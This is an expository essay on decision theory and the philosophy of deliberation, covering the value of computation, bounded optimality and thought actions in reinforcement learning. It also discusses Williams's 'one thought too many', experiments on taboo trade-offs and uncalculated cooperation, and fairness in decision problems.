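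A computation can therefore be informative without being valuable. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that choosing the most informative computation can be arbitrarily worse than choosing the most valuable one. To adapt its example, suppose a traveller has time to settle one of two questions. The first is which of two equally likely exits is nearer her hotel, and a wrong guess would leave her worse off by 2 units. The second is whether she has misread the date of her flight, which she thinks 10 per cent likely, and a mistake would leave her worse off by 100 units. Settling the first question gives her 1 bit of information but improves her prospects by only 1 unit, while settling the second gives her about 0.47 bits and improves them by 10.

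Russell and Wefald's formula values each computation as if it were the last before acting. To value a computation exactly, the program would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly. But the one-step approximation can misjudge computations that are useful only together.

For example, the agent who reads signals about a hidden digit is 80 per cent sure of her guess after one signal. A second signal will leave her either 94 per cent sure of it or undecided, and neither result would give her reason to switch answers. Under the formula, the second signal is therefore worth −0.05, the amount deducted for reading it, and she should stop. But if she reads until one answer is two signals ahead, she can expect about 0.84 from this point on, compared with 0.80 if she stops.

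The one-step rule may stop too soon, but it never continues when stopping would be best, because if taking just one more step is better than stopping now, then stopping can't be the best policy. Russell and Wefald call the assumption behind the rule "untenable in general". Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

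Later researchers tried to do without the approximation or improve on it. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues treat the choice of computations as a sequence of decisions to be optimised as a whole. They consider programs that estimate how good each move is by simulating games. Unlike plays on a slot machine, which can win money, simulated games are worth nothing in themselves, so a program should simulate a promising move again only if doing so might improve its final choice. According to *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015), their framework applies only to the first move in a tree of possible continuations, and so isn't a complete theory of search.

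A less ambitious remedy is to value several steps at once. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) recommends this when an agent can measure the same item repeatedly, because the one-step approximation can then badly underestimate the value of measuring. But working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, and a program may have to do it many times before each decision. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, found that rough estimates of the value of information could save a lot of computation without making the final decisions much worse. This is a practical way to handle the regress, but one still has to decide how rough the estimates should be.

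### Leaving the choice to a designer

An agent wouldn't have to choose a procedure if somebody else had already given her a good one. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian define a program as bounded optimal for a given computer and environment if no other program the computer can run would do better there on average. To show why speed matters, an essay published by Edge describes someone who sees a car approaching a pedestrian. Deciding to pull the pedestrian out of the way is little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

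*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) contrasts bounded optimality with theories that optimise a trade-off between utility and the resources used in computing. Bounded optimality instead limits the choice to programs the computer can run. Slow programs get no separate penalty, but they do worse because the world changes while they run. The chosen program need not estimate the value of its computations, and might be a simple list of rules if nothing else the computer could run would do better.

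Russell and Subramanian argue that such programs are desirable and that it is possible to construct some and prove them bounded optimal. They are less sure that artificial intelligence can usefully be defined as the study of bounded optimality. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* also introduces asymptotic bounded optimality, a weaker standard that may be easier to meet. Roughly, a program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it would do at least as well as any rival when its computer is faster than the rival's by some fixed factor.

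This stops the regress for the agent, who runs the program she has. It also gives a coherent standard, since a program can be the best one available even if nobody has worked out that it is. But the designer still has to decide how long to look for a better program and which methods to use. The designer could ask a second designer for a good procedure for designing programs, but the second designer would face the same problem.

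The problem may be less pressing for the designer, because she can think once about a procedure that will be used for many decisions. Suppose she is programming a navigation device that could either guess at each fork, which is worth 5.4, or calculate, which is worth 5.5. Suppose also that finding out which is better would take effort with a disvalue of 50, which is too much for one fork. If she would otherwise have the device guess, finding out gains 0.1 per fork, so it is worth the effort when the device will meet more than 500 forks. Natural selection can also produce good procedures without anyone deliberating about them, though it doesn't guarantee that they are optimal.

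Bounded optimality offers less help to the walker, because nobody is going to reprogram her. If she considers which procedure would be best, she does so with the mind she already has. A good procedure may also do badly on a particular occasion. For example, if always taking the left path saves more time than it wastes, a bounded-optimal program might follow that rule even on a day when a glance at the map would have shown that the bridge was down. We can then criticise the action without criticising the program, much as Thorstad assesses actions and ways of deciding separately.

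### Thoughts as actions in reinforcement learning

An agent can also acquire a way of thinking by learning from rewards. In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries out actions and becomes more likely to take those that lead to more reward. Its situation is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards worth less. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) adds thought states and thought actions. At each step the agent takes either an ordinary action, which can change the world and bring a reward, or a thought action, which changes only its thought state and brings no reward. Its policy specifies what to do for each combination of world state and thought state.

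Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy never includes a thought action. Suppose a policy had the agent think for k steps and then act. Thinking leaves the world unchanged, so the agent could have taken the same action at once. Waiting multiplies the value of everything that follows by γᵏ, which is less than 1. This is close to Schwarz's argument that calculating is never the best option, because in both cases thinking is useless to an agent that could just do what it would end up doing anyway.

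Thinking can still be useful to an agent that hasn't yet learned the best policy. In Hanna and Corrado's illustration, an agent moves along a row of ten positions with a goal at the right-hand end. At first, it always walks away from the goal in its first thought state and towards the goal in its second. After one round of improvement, it switches to the second thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks straight there from nearby positions but still thinks first when it is further away. After ten rounds, it walks towards the goal in either thought state and no longer thinks.

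Their main theorem generalises this example. In a standard method called policy iteration, the agent repeatedly replaces each choice with the one that looks best given how it currently behaves. If it switches from an ordinary action to a thought action, then the new thought state must have a higher value than the old one:

v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

Here s is the state of the world, τ is the old thought state and τ′ is the new one. The agent has to gain enough from the change to make up for the delay, so it stops thinking when another step wouldn't gain it enough. It can't gain anything from changing its thought state unless it already behaves better in some thought states than in others. Whether learning produces thinking therefore depends on what the agent could do at the start.

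Hanna and Corrado argue that large language models meet this condition. They asked 11 models to add up lists of numbers. When a model had to answer immediately, it was right at most 7.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the intermediate sums to the question, accuracy ranged from 28.5 to 96.1 per cent. The right intermediate text therefore makes a correct answer much more likely. But the researchers supplied that text and left only the last addition to the model, so the test doesn't show how often a model would produce such text unprompted.

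In a second experiment, a program first learned to walk to either of two opposite corners of a grid. It could also output a label for each corner, which had no effect on the grid. It then had to learn to visit both corners in order. Programs that could output the labels learned significantly faster than those that couldn't. A trained program output the first label, walked to the first corner, output the second label and walked to the second corner. The labels worked as thoughts by triggering skills that the program already had.

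The theory also assumes that rewards are never negative. If every ordinary action were unpleasant, an agent could keep thinking forever just to put off acting, much as many people put off a dental visit by thinking carefully about which dentist to see.

### Utility that depends on the thoughts themselves

All these theories value thinking for what it leads to and count the resources it uses against it. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, defends this approach for inference, which he treats as "merely a means to an end". In one of his examples, a waiter brings three dishes to a table of three. Once he knows who ordered the first two, he infers who ordered the third. He could infer many other things from the same information, but this inference lets him put the last plate in the right place. Icard also mentions an interpretation of the philosopher John Dewey on which some mental states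 can be ends in themselves. For the widower who wants to think about his wife every day, thinking about her is such an end.

Suppose the widower is choosing a hotel. He can recall places he and his wife enjoyed, or he can read a guidebook. Each would take an hour and lead him to the same hotel, but he would much rather remember. If complexity measures only time or memory use, Halpern and Pass's model gives the two procedures the same utility. The model can represent his preference only if utility depends on the thoughts that occur while the procedure runs. Halpern and Pass define the complexity function broadly enough to encode these thoughts, although they don't use it for that. The widower would still be choosing a procedure, not particular memories.

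If the value of the thoughts simply adds to the value of the decision, the value of computation needs one more term:

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ EU(a | r)] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c) + E[w(h)]

Here h is the sequence of thoughts that c produces, and w(h) is what having them is worth to the agent. Suppose the debtor would save 5 by spending ten minutes on her bank statements, and those ten minutes are worth 1 to her. Under the original formula, looking at the statements has a value of 4. If having the thoughts is worth −6 to her, the value falls to −2, and she has reason not to look. The term w(h) can also be positive, so the widower may have reason to think about his wife even when it doesn't help him decide anything.

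Designers would also have to reconsider how they rank programs. Two programs that perform equally well may produce very different thoughts, and a standard based only on performance would give them the same rank. If the agent cares about its thoughts, the designer has to decide whether to count that in the ranking.

Hanna and Corrado's result changes the most. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that the best ordinary action is worth 0.5 in the agent's present thought state and 0.8 in another. Switching is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent should think first. If the thought is unpleasant enough to subtract 0.3, switching is worth only 0.42, and the agent should act at once even though it would act better after thinking.

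A pleasant thought creates the opposite problem. Suppose an agent can take a final action worth 1, or first have a thought that is worth 0.2 in itself. Thinking once and then acting is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, which is better than acting immediately. But after the thought, the agent faces the same choice, so it thinks again. Thinking forever is worth 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the optimal policy is never to act. The agent will eventually act if the pleasure fades quickly enough. If the thought is worth 0.2 the first time, 0.12 the second and 0.05 or less after that, the agent should have it twice and then act.

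## Preferring not to have considered something

An agent who enjoys a thought can have it twice and then act. A thought she would rather not have had is harder to deal with if she can't decide what to do without having it. Suppose a magazine offers a woman money for a secret that her best friend told her, and she wants to refuse without working out how much the friendship is worth to her. Suppose also that refusing at once is worth 10 to her, refusing after weighing the offer 6, and accepting after weighing it 3. If she compares these figures, she will find that refusing at once is best, but by then she has weighed the offer, and the most she can get is 6.

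The walker at the fork also lost something by calculating, but she could ask whether calculating was worth the trouble without working out which path to take. When the woman with the secret asks whether the offer is worth considering, she is already considering it. Expected utility theory still ranks her outcomes correctly, but she can't use it to reach the outcome it ranks highest.

Her preference not to treat the question as open also differs from that of a patient who avoids bad news so as not to dwell on a painful answer.

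### One thought too many

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's essay "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). A man can save only one of two people in equal danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams was responding to Charles Fried, who had looked for a principle to justify saving the wife. Williams wrote that she might hope her husband's motivating thought, fully spelled out, would be that she is his wife. If it also includes the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many".

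Williams objects to the motive of a man whose love moves him to save his wife only if a moral rule allows it. The objection doesn't depend on the extra thought being false or delaying the rescue, and it doesn't apply to a philosopher who writes the thought in a book. Williams thought that deep attachments can't always give way to impartial morality, because without them people would have too little reason to go on living, and so too little reason to care about morality.

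Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results, but they usually deny that the man must compare the two rescues. They say their theory explains what makes an act right, not what to think about while acting. A good agent may follow a rule without consulting it, as a fluent speaker follows the rules of grammar. In "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984), Peter Railton describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to living in whatever way does the most good. Such a life may include many occasions when he doesn't ask what would do the most good. He saves his wife out of love, and his consequentialism shows only in that he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible.

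This reply has the awkward result that the best disposition for someone to have may lead him to do what is wrong by the consequentialist standard. Railton imagines Juan, who flies to see his wife Linda when she is unhappy, although the fare would do more good as a gift to charity. But if Juan were the kind of man who gave the money away, he might be a worse husband and do less good over his whole life.

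The reply also may not satisfy the wife. Her husband no longer has the extra thought during the rescue, but his devotion still depends on his belief that it is defensible. In a 2012 essay on Williams's phrase, Susan Wolf argued against reading it as a complaint only about the moment of action. On her view, a husband who concludes in a calm moment that he would save his wife, provided morality permits it, may already have had one thought too many.

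### The hospital administrator

We can't tell from philosophers' intuitions about the wife whether other people think less of someone for weighing a choice. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* for what they call sacred values, which a community treats as too important to compare with things like money. They write that "to compare is to destroy," and suggest that anyone who puts a price on a friendship or a child has already failed as a friend or parent.

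In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, 228 participants each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. Half of the versions involve what the researchers call a taboo trade-off, in which Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on other things the hospital needs, such as equipment and higher salaries. The other half involve a tragic trade-off, in which two boys need a transplant and there is only one liver. Robert either decides easily and quickly, or finds the decision very difficult and makes it only after long thought. The researchers combined participants' ratings of Robert and his decision into an index of moral outrage from 1 to 7.

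| Robert's choice | Outrage if quick and easy | Outrage if slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny rather than the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The money rather than Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny rather than the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy rather than Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants judged Robert more harshly for deliberating about the money, even when he then saved Johnny. Their rating of 3.43 is below the middle of the scale, so "condemned" would be too strong. When he had to choose between two children, participants thought better of him for taking his time, so they objected to what he was comparing rather than to deliberation in general. But in the story a slow decision was always a difficult one too, so they may have objected more to the money tempting him than to how long he thought about it.

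The researchers also predicted that people would feel tainted by contemplating a taboo trade-off themselves, even if they rejected it. In another experiment, they asked politically active students to judge a list of transactions that included selling votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. They also asked how willing the students would be to campaign against legalising the sale of adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, liberals averaged 5.68 if asked this after judging the list and 4.35 if asked before. Conservatives averaged 5.46 and 4.48. Libertarians and socialists gave much the same answers either way. The results for liberals and conservatives fit the prediction, but the researchers acknowledge that the list may instead have made legalisation seem more of a threat.

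Whether a trade-off is taboo also depends on how people describe it. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. The hospital's new equipment might save other children, in which case Robert would be weighing lives against lives. But to find that out, he would have to think about what else the money could do.

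### Looking at the temptation

People might distrust the slow Robert because of what he could do next time, when the sum is larger. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) turned this idea into a game in *Cooperate without looking*. In each round, a player receives an envelope that contains the size of her temptation, which is what she would get by defecting. She chooses whether to look inside, then cooperates or defects. Her partner sees whether she looked and what she did, and either leaves or stays. If he stays, there is another round with probability w.

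Each time she cooperates, she gets a and he gets b. If she defects, he gets a negative amount d, and she gets a low amount cₗ with probability p or a high amount cₕ otherwise. Both cₗ and cₕ are larger than a. In the model, pb + (1 − p)d is negative, so he would rather have no relationship than one with a player who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

If the two cooperate for as long as the game lasts, she can expect a/(1 − w) in total. Suppose the partner leaves any player who looks or defects. Once she has looked, she has nothing more to gain from the relationship, so she may as well defect whatever the envelope says. She therefore does best to cooperate without looking if

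a/(1 − w) ≥ p × cₗ + (1 − p) × cₕ

Now suppose the partner leaves only if she defects. She can look safely, so she will sometimes know that the temptation is high. She will still cooperate in those rounds only if

a/(1 − w) ≥ cₕ

The conditions do not always hold together. Suppose a is 0.5 and w is 0.9, so that the relationship is worth 5 to the player. The temptation is 1 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1. A player who never looks faces an average temptation of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1, which is less than 5, so she cooperates. A player who looks will defect when the temptation is 12.

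If her partner tolerated her looking, she could cooperate in most rounds and take the 12 when it came, which would be worth about 8.7 to her. If her cooperation is worth 1 to him and her defection −20, he would get about −5.8 on average from a player who looks, compared with 10 from one who never does. He therefore has reason to leave as soon as she looks.

The player gets 5 if she doesn't look in the envelope and 2.1 if she does, so free information makes her worse off, even if she doesn't dislike thinking about temptation. Good's theorem doesn't apply because looking changes what her partner does.

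Hoffman and colleagues show that even a small chance that the player will look gives the partner reason to pay attention to whether she does. But the game always has another equilibrium, in which the player always defects and the partner always leaves, so trust may not develop. The model also assumes that the player can't look in secret. With these numbers, she would gain 3.7 by secretly opening the envelopes. The researchers think the assumption is often realistic because people give themselves away by hesitating or asking questions. One of their examples is a colleague who, when asked to proofread a paper, first asks how long it is.

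Under the model, Williams's wife might mind the extra thought because a husband who checks whether he is permitted to save her may one day find that he isn't. Her preference would then be instrumental to having a husband she can rely on. If she were certain that he would always save her, the model would give her no reason to care whether he checked first. If she would care anyway, her preference is final, and the model doesn't explain it.

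### Experiments on uncalculated help

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested whether people avoid calculating the cost of cooperating in order to seem trustworthy. In one experiment, participants could find out exactly what cooperating would cost before deciding whether to do it. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating if others could see how they decided. Observers trusted people who cooperated without calculating more than those who calculated first, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

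Later evidence is mixed. The study's entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), and classes that attempt as failed. Engeler and Raihani (2024) had more success in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. Participants received 10 pence, which they could use to help someone whom another person had apparently treated unfairly. Helping would cost between nothing and 10 pence, and participants could check the exact amount before deciding. An observer then decided how much of another 10 pence to entrust to the participant. The researchers tripled this amount, and the participant chose what share to give back.

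When observers couldn't see whether participants had checked, 78 per cent did, and when observers could see, 69 per cent did. Helpers who hadn't checked gave back 48.7 per cent of what they received, compared with 43.5 per cent for those who had, so not checking was a sign of trustworthiness. It is less clear that observers noticed, since they entrusted 63.4 per cent of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6 per cent to those who had, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The difference was somewhat larger, and significant, among participants who had understood the instructions well.

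Engeler and Raihani ran similar experiments in which participants could pay to punish the person who had behaved unfairly. Observers didn't clearly trust punishers more for not checking the cost, so people don't seem to admire every kind of uncalculated decision. Most participants also checked the cost of helping, even when someone could see them do it. They may have expected checking to do little harm to their reputations, or seen nothing wrong with it when only a few pence were at stake.

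### Problems that reward a way of reasoning

In these experiments, two people who make the same decision can fare differently because of how they reached it. Some decision theorists set such problems aside when they compare theories of rational choice. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call a problem fair if its outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, so that her reasoning affects what she gets only through what she decides.

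Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness condition allows for people who read minds. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. They count this problem as fair because the predictor cares about the agent's reasoning only as a guide to which boxes he will take. The problem would be unfair if she scanned his brain and fined him for accepting a certain decision theory. They exclude such problems because someone could invent one to penalise any theory, and the fine would not be evidence of whether the theory gives good advice.

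The obvious objection is that other people do respond to how we think. Robert saves Johnny whether he decides quickly or slowly, but participants think less of him if he is slow. His problem is unfair by this definition, yet employers, voters and spouses make similar judgments every day. A theory of rational choice that did not cover such cases would leave out a large part of life.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they use the condition to compare theories, not to limit which problems a theory covers. An agent facing an unfair problem can still count other people's reactions among the outcomes. If she can choose whether to look in an envelope, looking is part of her behaviour, so the game is fair after all. She can compare looking with not looking as she would any two options. The reply works less well if people penalise her for a comparison she makes in her head. Suppose a millionaire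 with a brain scanner offers $1,000 to anyone who chooses tea over coffee without comparing them. Someone who works out that this is what she should do has probably compared the drinks already and lost the money, while someone who always drinks tea wins it.

Observers who penalise a way of thinking are often trying to predict behaviour, as Newcomb's predictor does. In the envelope game, the partner leaves a player who looks, because he expects her to defect when she sees the 12. A perfect predictor would stay with a player who always looks and always cooperates. The partner leaves her too, so she is penalised for how she reasons rather than for anything she would do to him. With the numbers above, though, she would have to give up 12 for a relationship worth 5, so her partner would need good evidence before believing that she would always cooperate.

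### Deciding in advance

If weighing an option when it comes up does harm, an agent might do better to decide beforehand by ranking procedures instead of actions. This works in the envelope game, where the player can work out before the first envelope arrives that the average temptation is 2.1 and the relationship is worth 5, and decide never to look. Her partner objects to her opening envelopes but not to her knowing what they usually contain. Similarly, someone can decide to say yes whenever a close friend asks her to proofread something, because she knows that most papers are short.

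She must be able to apply such a policy without weighing the case in front of her. If she makes an exception for papers of more than 100 pages, she has to ask about the length again. It also helps if the policy gives her something to do. Resolving never to think about selling a friend's secret may only bring the idea to mind, as attempts to suppress a thought often do, but she can easily say no and change the subject.

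She may also need to review the policy. If the chance of a temptation of 12 rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the average would be 5.4, and cooperating without looking would no longer be worthwhile. She could notice this from a general change in her circumstances, without opening an envelope. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that love works this way, and that people fall out of love after a lasting change in their alternatives but not over one passing temptation.

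How much a policy helps the woman with the secret depends on exactly what she minds. Suppose she expects ten offers. If her utility falls by 4 each time she weighs her friendship against money, then weighing it once in advance to set a policy lowers her utility by 4 instead of 40. But if she minds *ever* having weighed it, the first time lowers her utility by 4 and later times don't lower it further, so she gains nothing from a policy she reaches by weighing it.

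She could avoid even the first loss by adopting a more general policy, with no particular friend in mind, of never selling what people tell her in confidence. A hospital board could similarly limit what it spends on each patient before anyone knows that the next one is Johnny. This would spare Robert the comparison, but only because the board had already made it, and the public might think less of the board for doing so. Refusing to make such comparisons can also leave others to bear the consequences. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people gain trust by supporting bans on taboo trade-offs, such as the ban on euthanasia, while the harm from the bans falls on society as a whole.

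A policy fails when adopting it requires the thought that the agent, or someone she cares about, objects to. A wife may not be reassured to learn that her husband once compared several ways of treating her and found that unthinking devotion had the highest expected utility. Hoffman and colleagues make a similar point about prenuptial agreements. A couple could sign one so that they never have to discuss money again, but just suggesting one can damage the relationship.

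In such cases, a person can avoid the thought only by having the right disposition without having chosen it for its benefits. Hoffman and colleagues think that when people cooperate without looking, it is usually because learning or evolved emotions make looking feel wrong, not because they have consciously adopted a strategy. A man who simply loves his wife can save her without the extra thought, and expected utility theory may rank his disposition above every alternative. But he can't use that ranking to acquire the disposition, or to check that it is still the best one, without having the thought his wife hoped he would never have.
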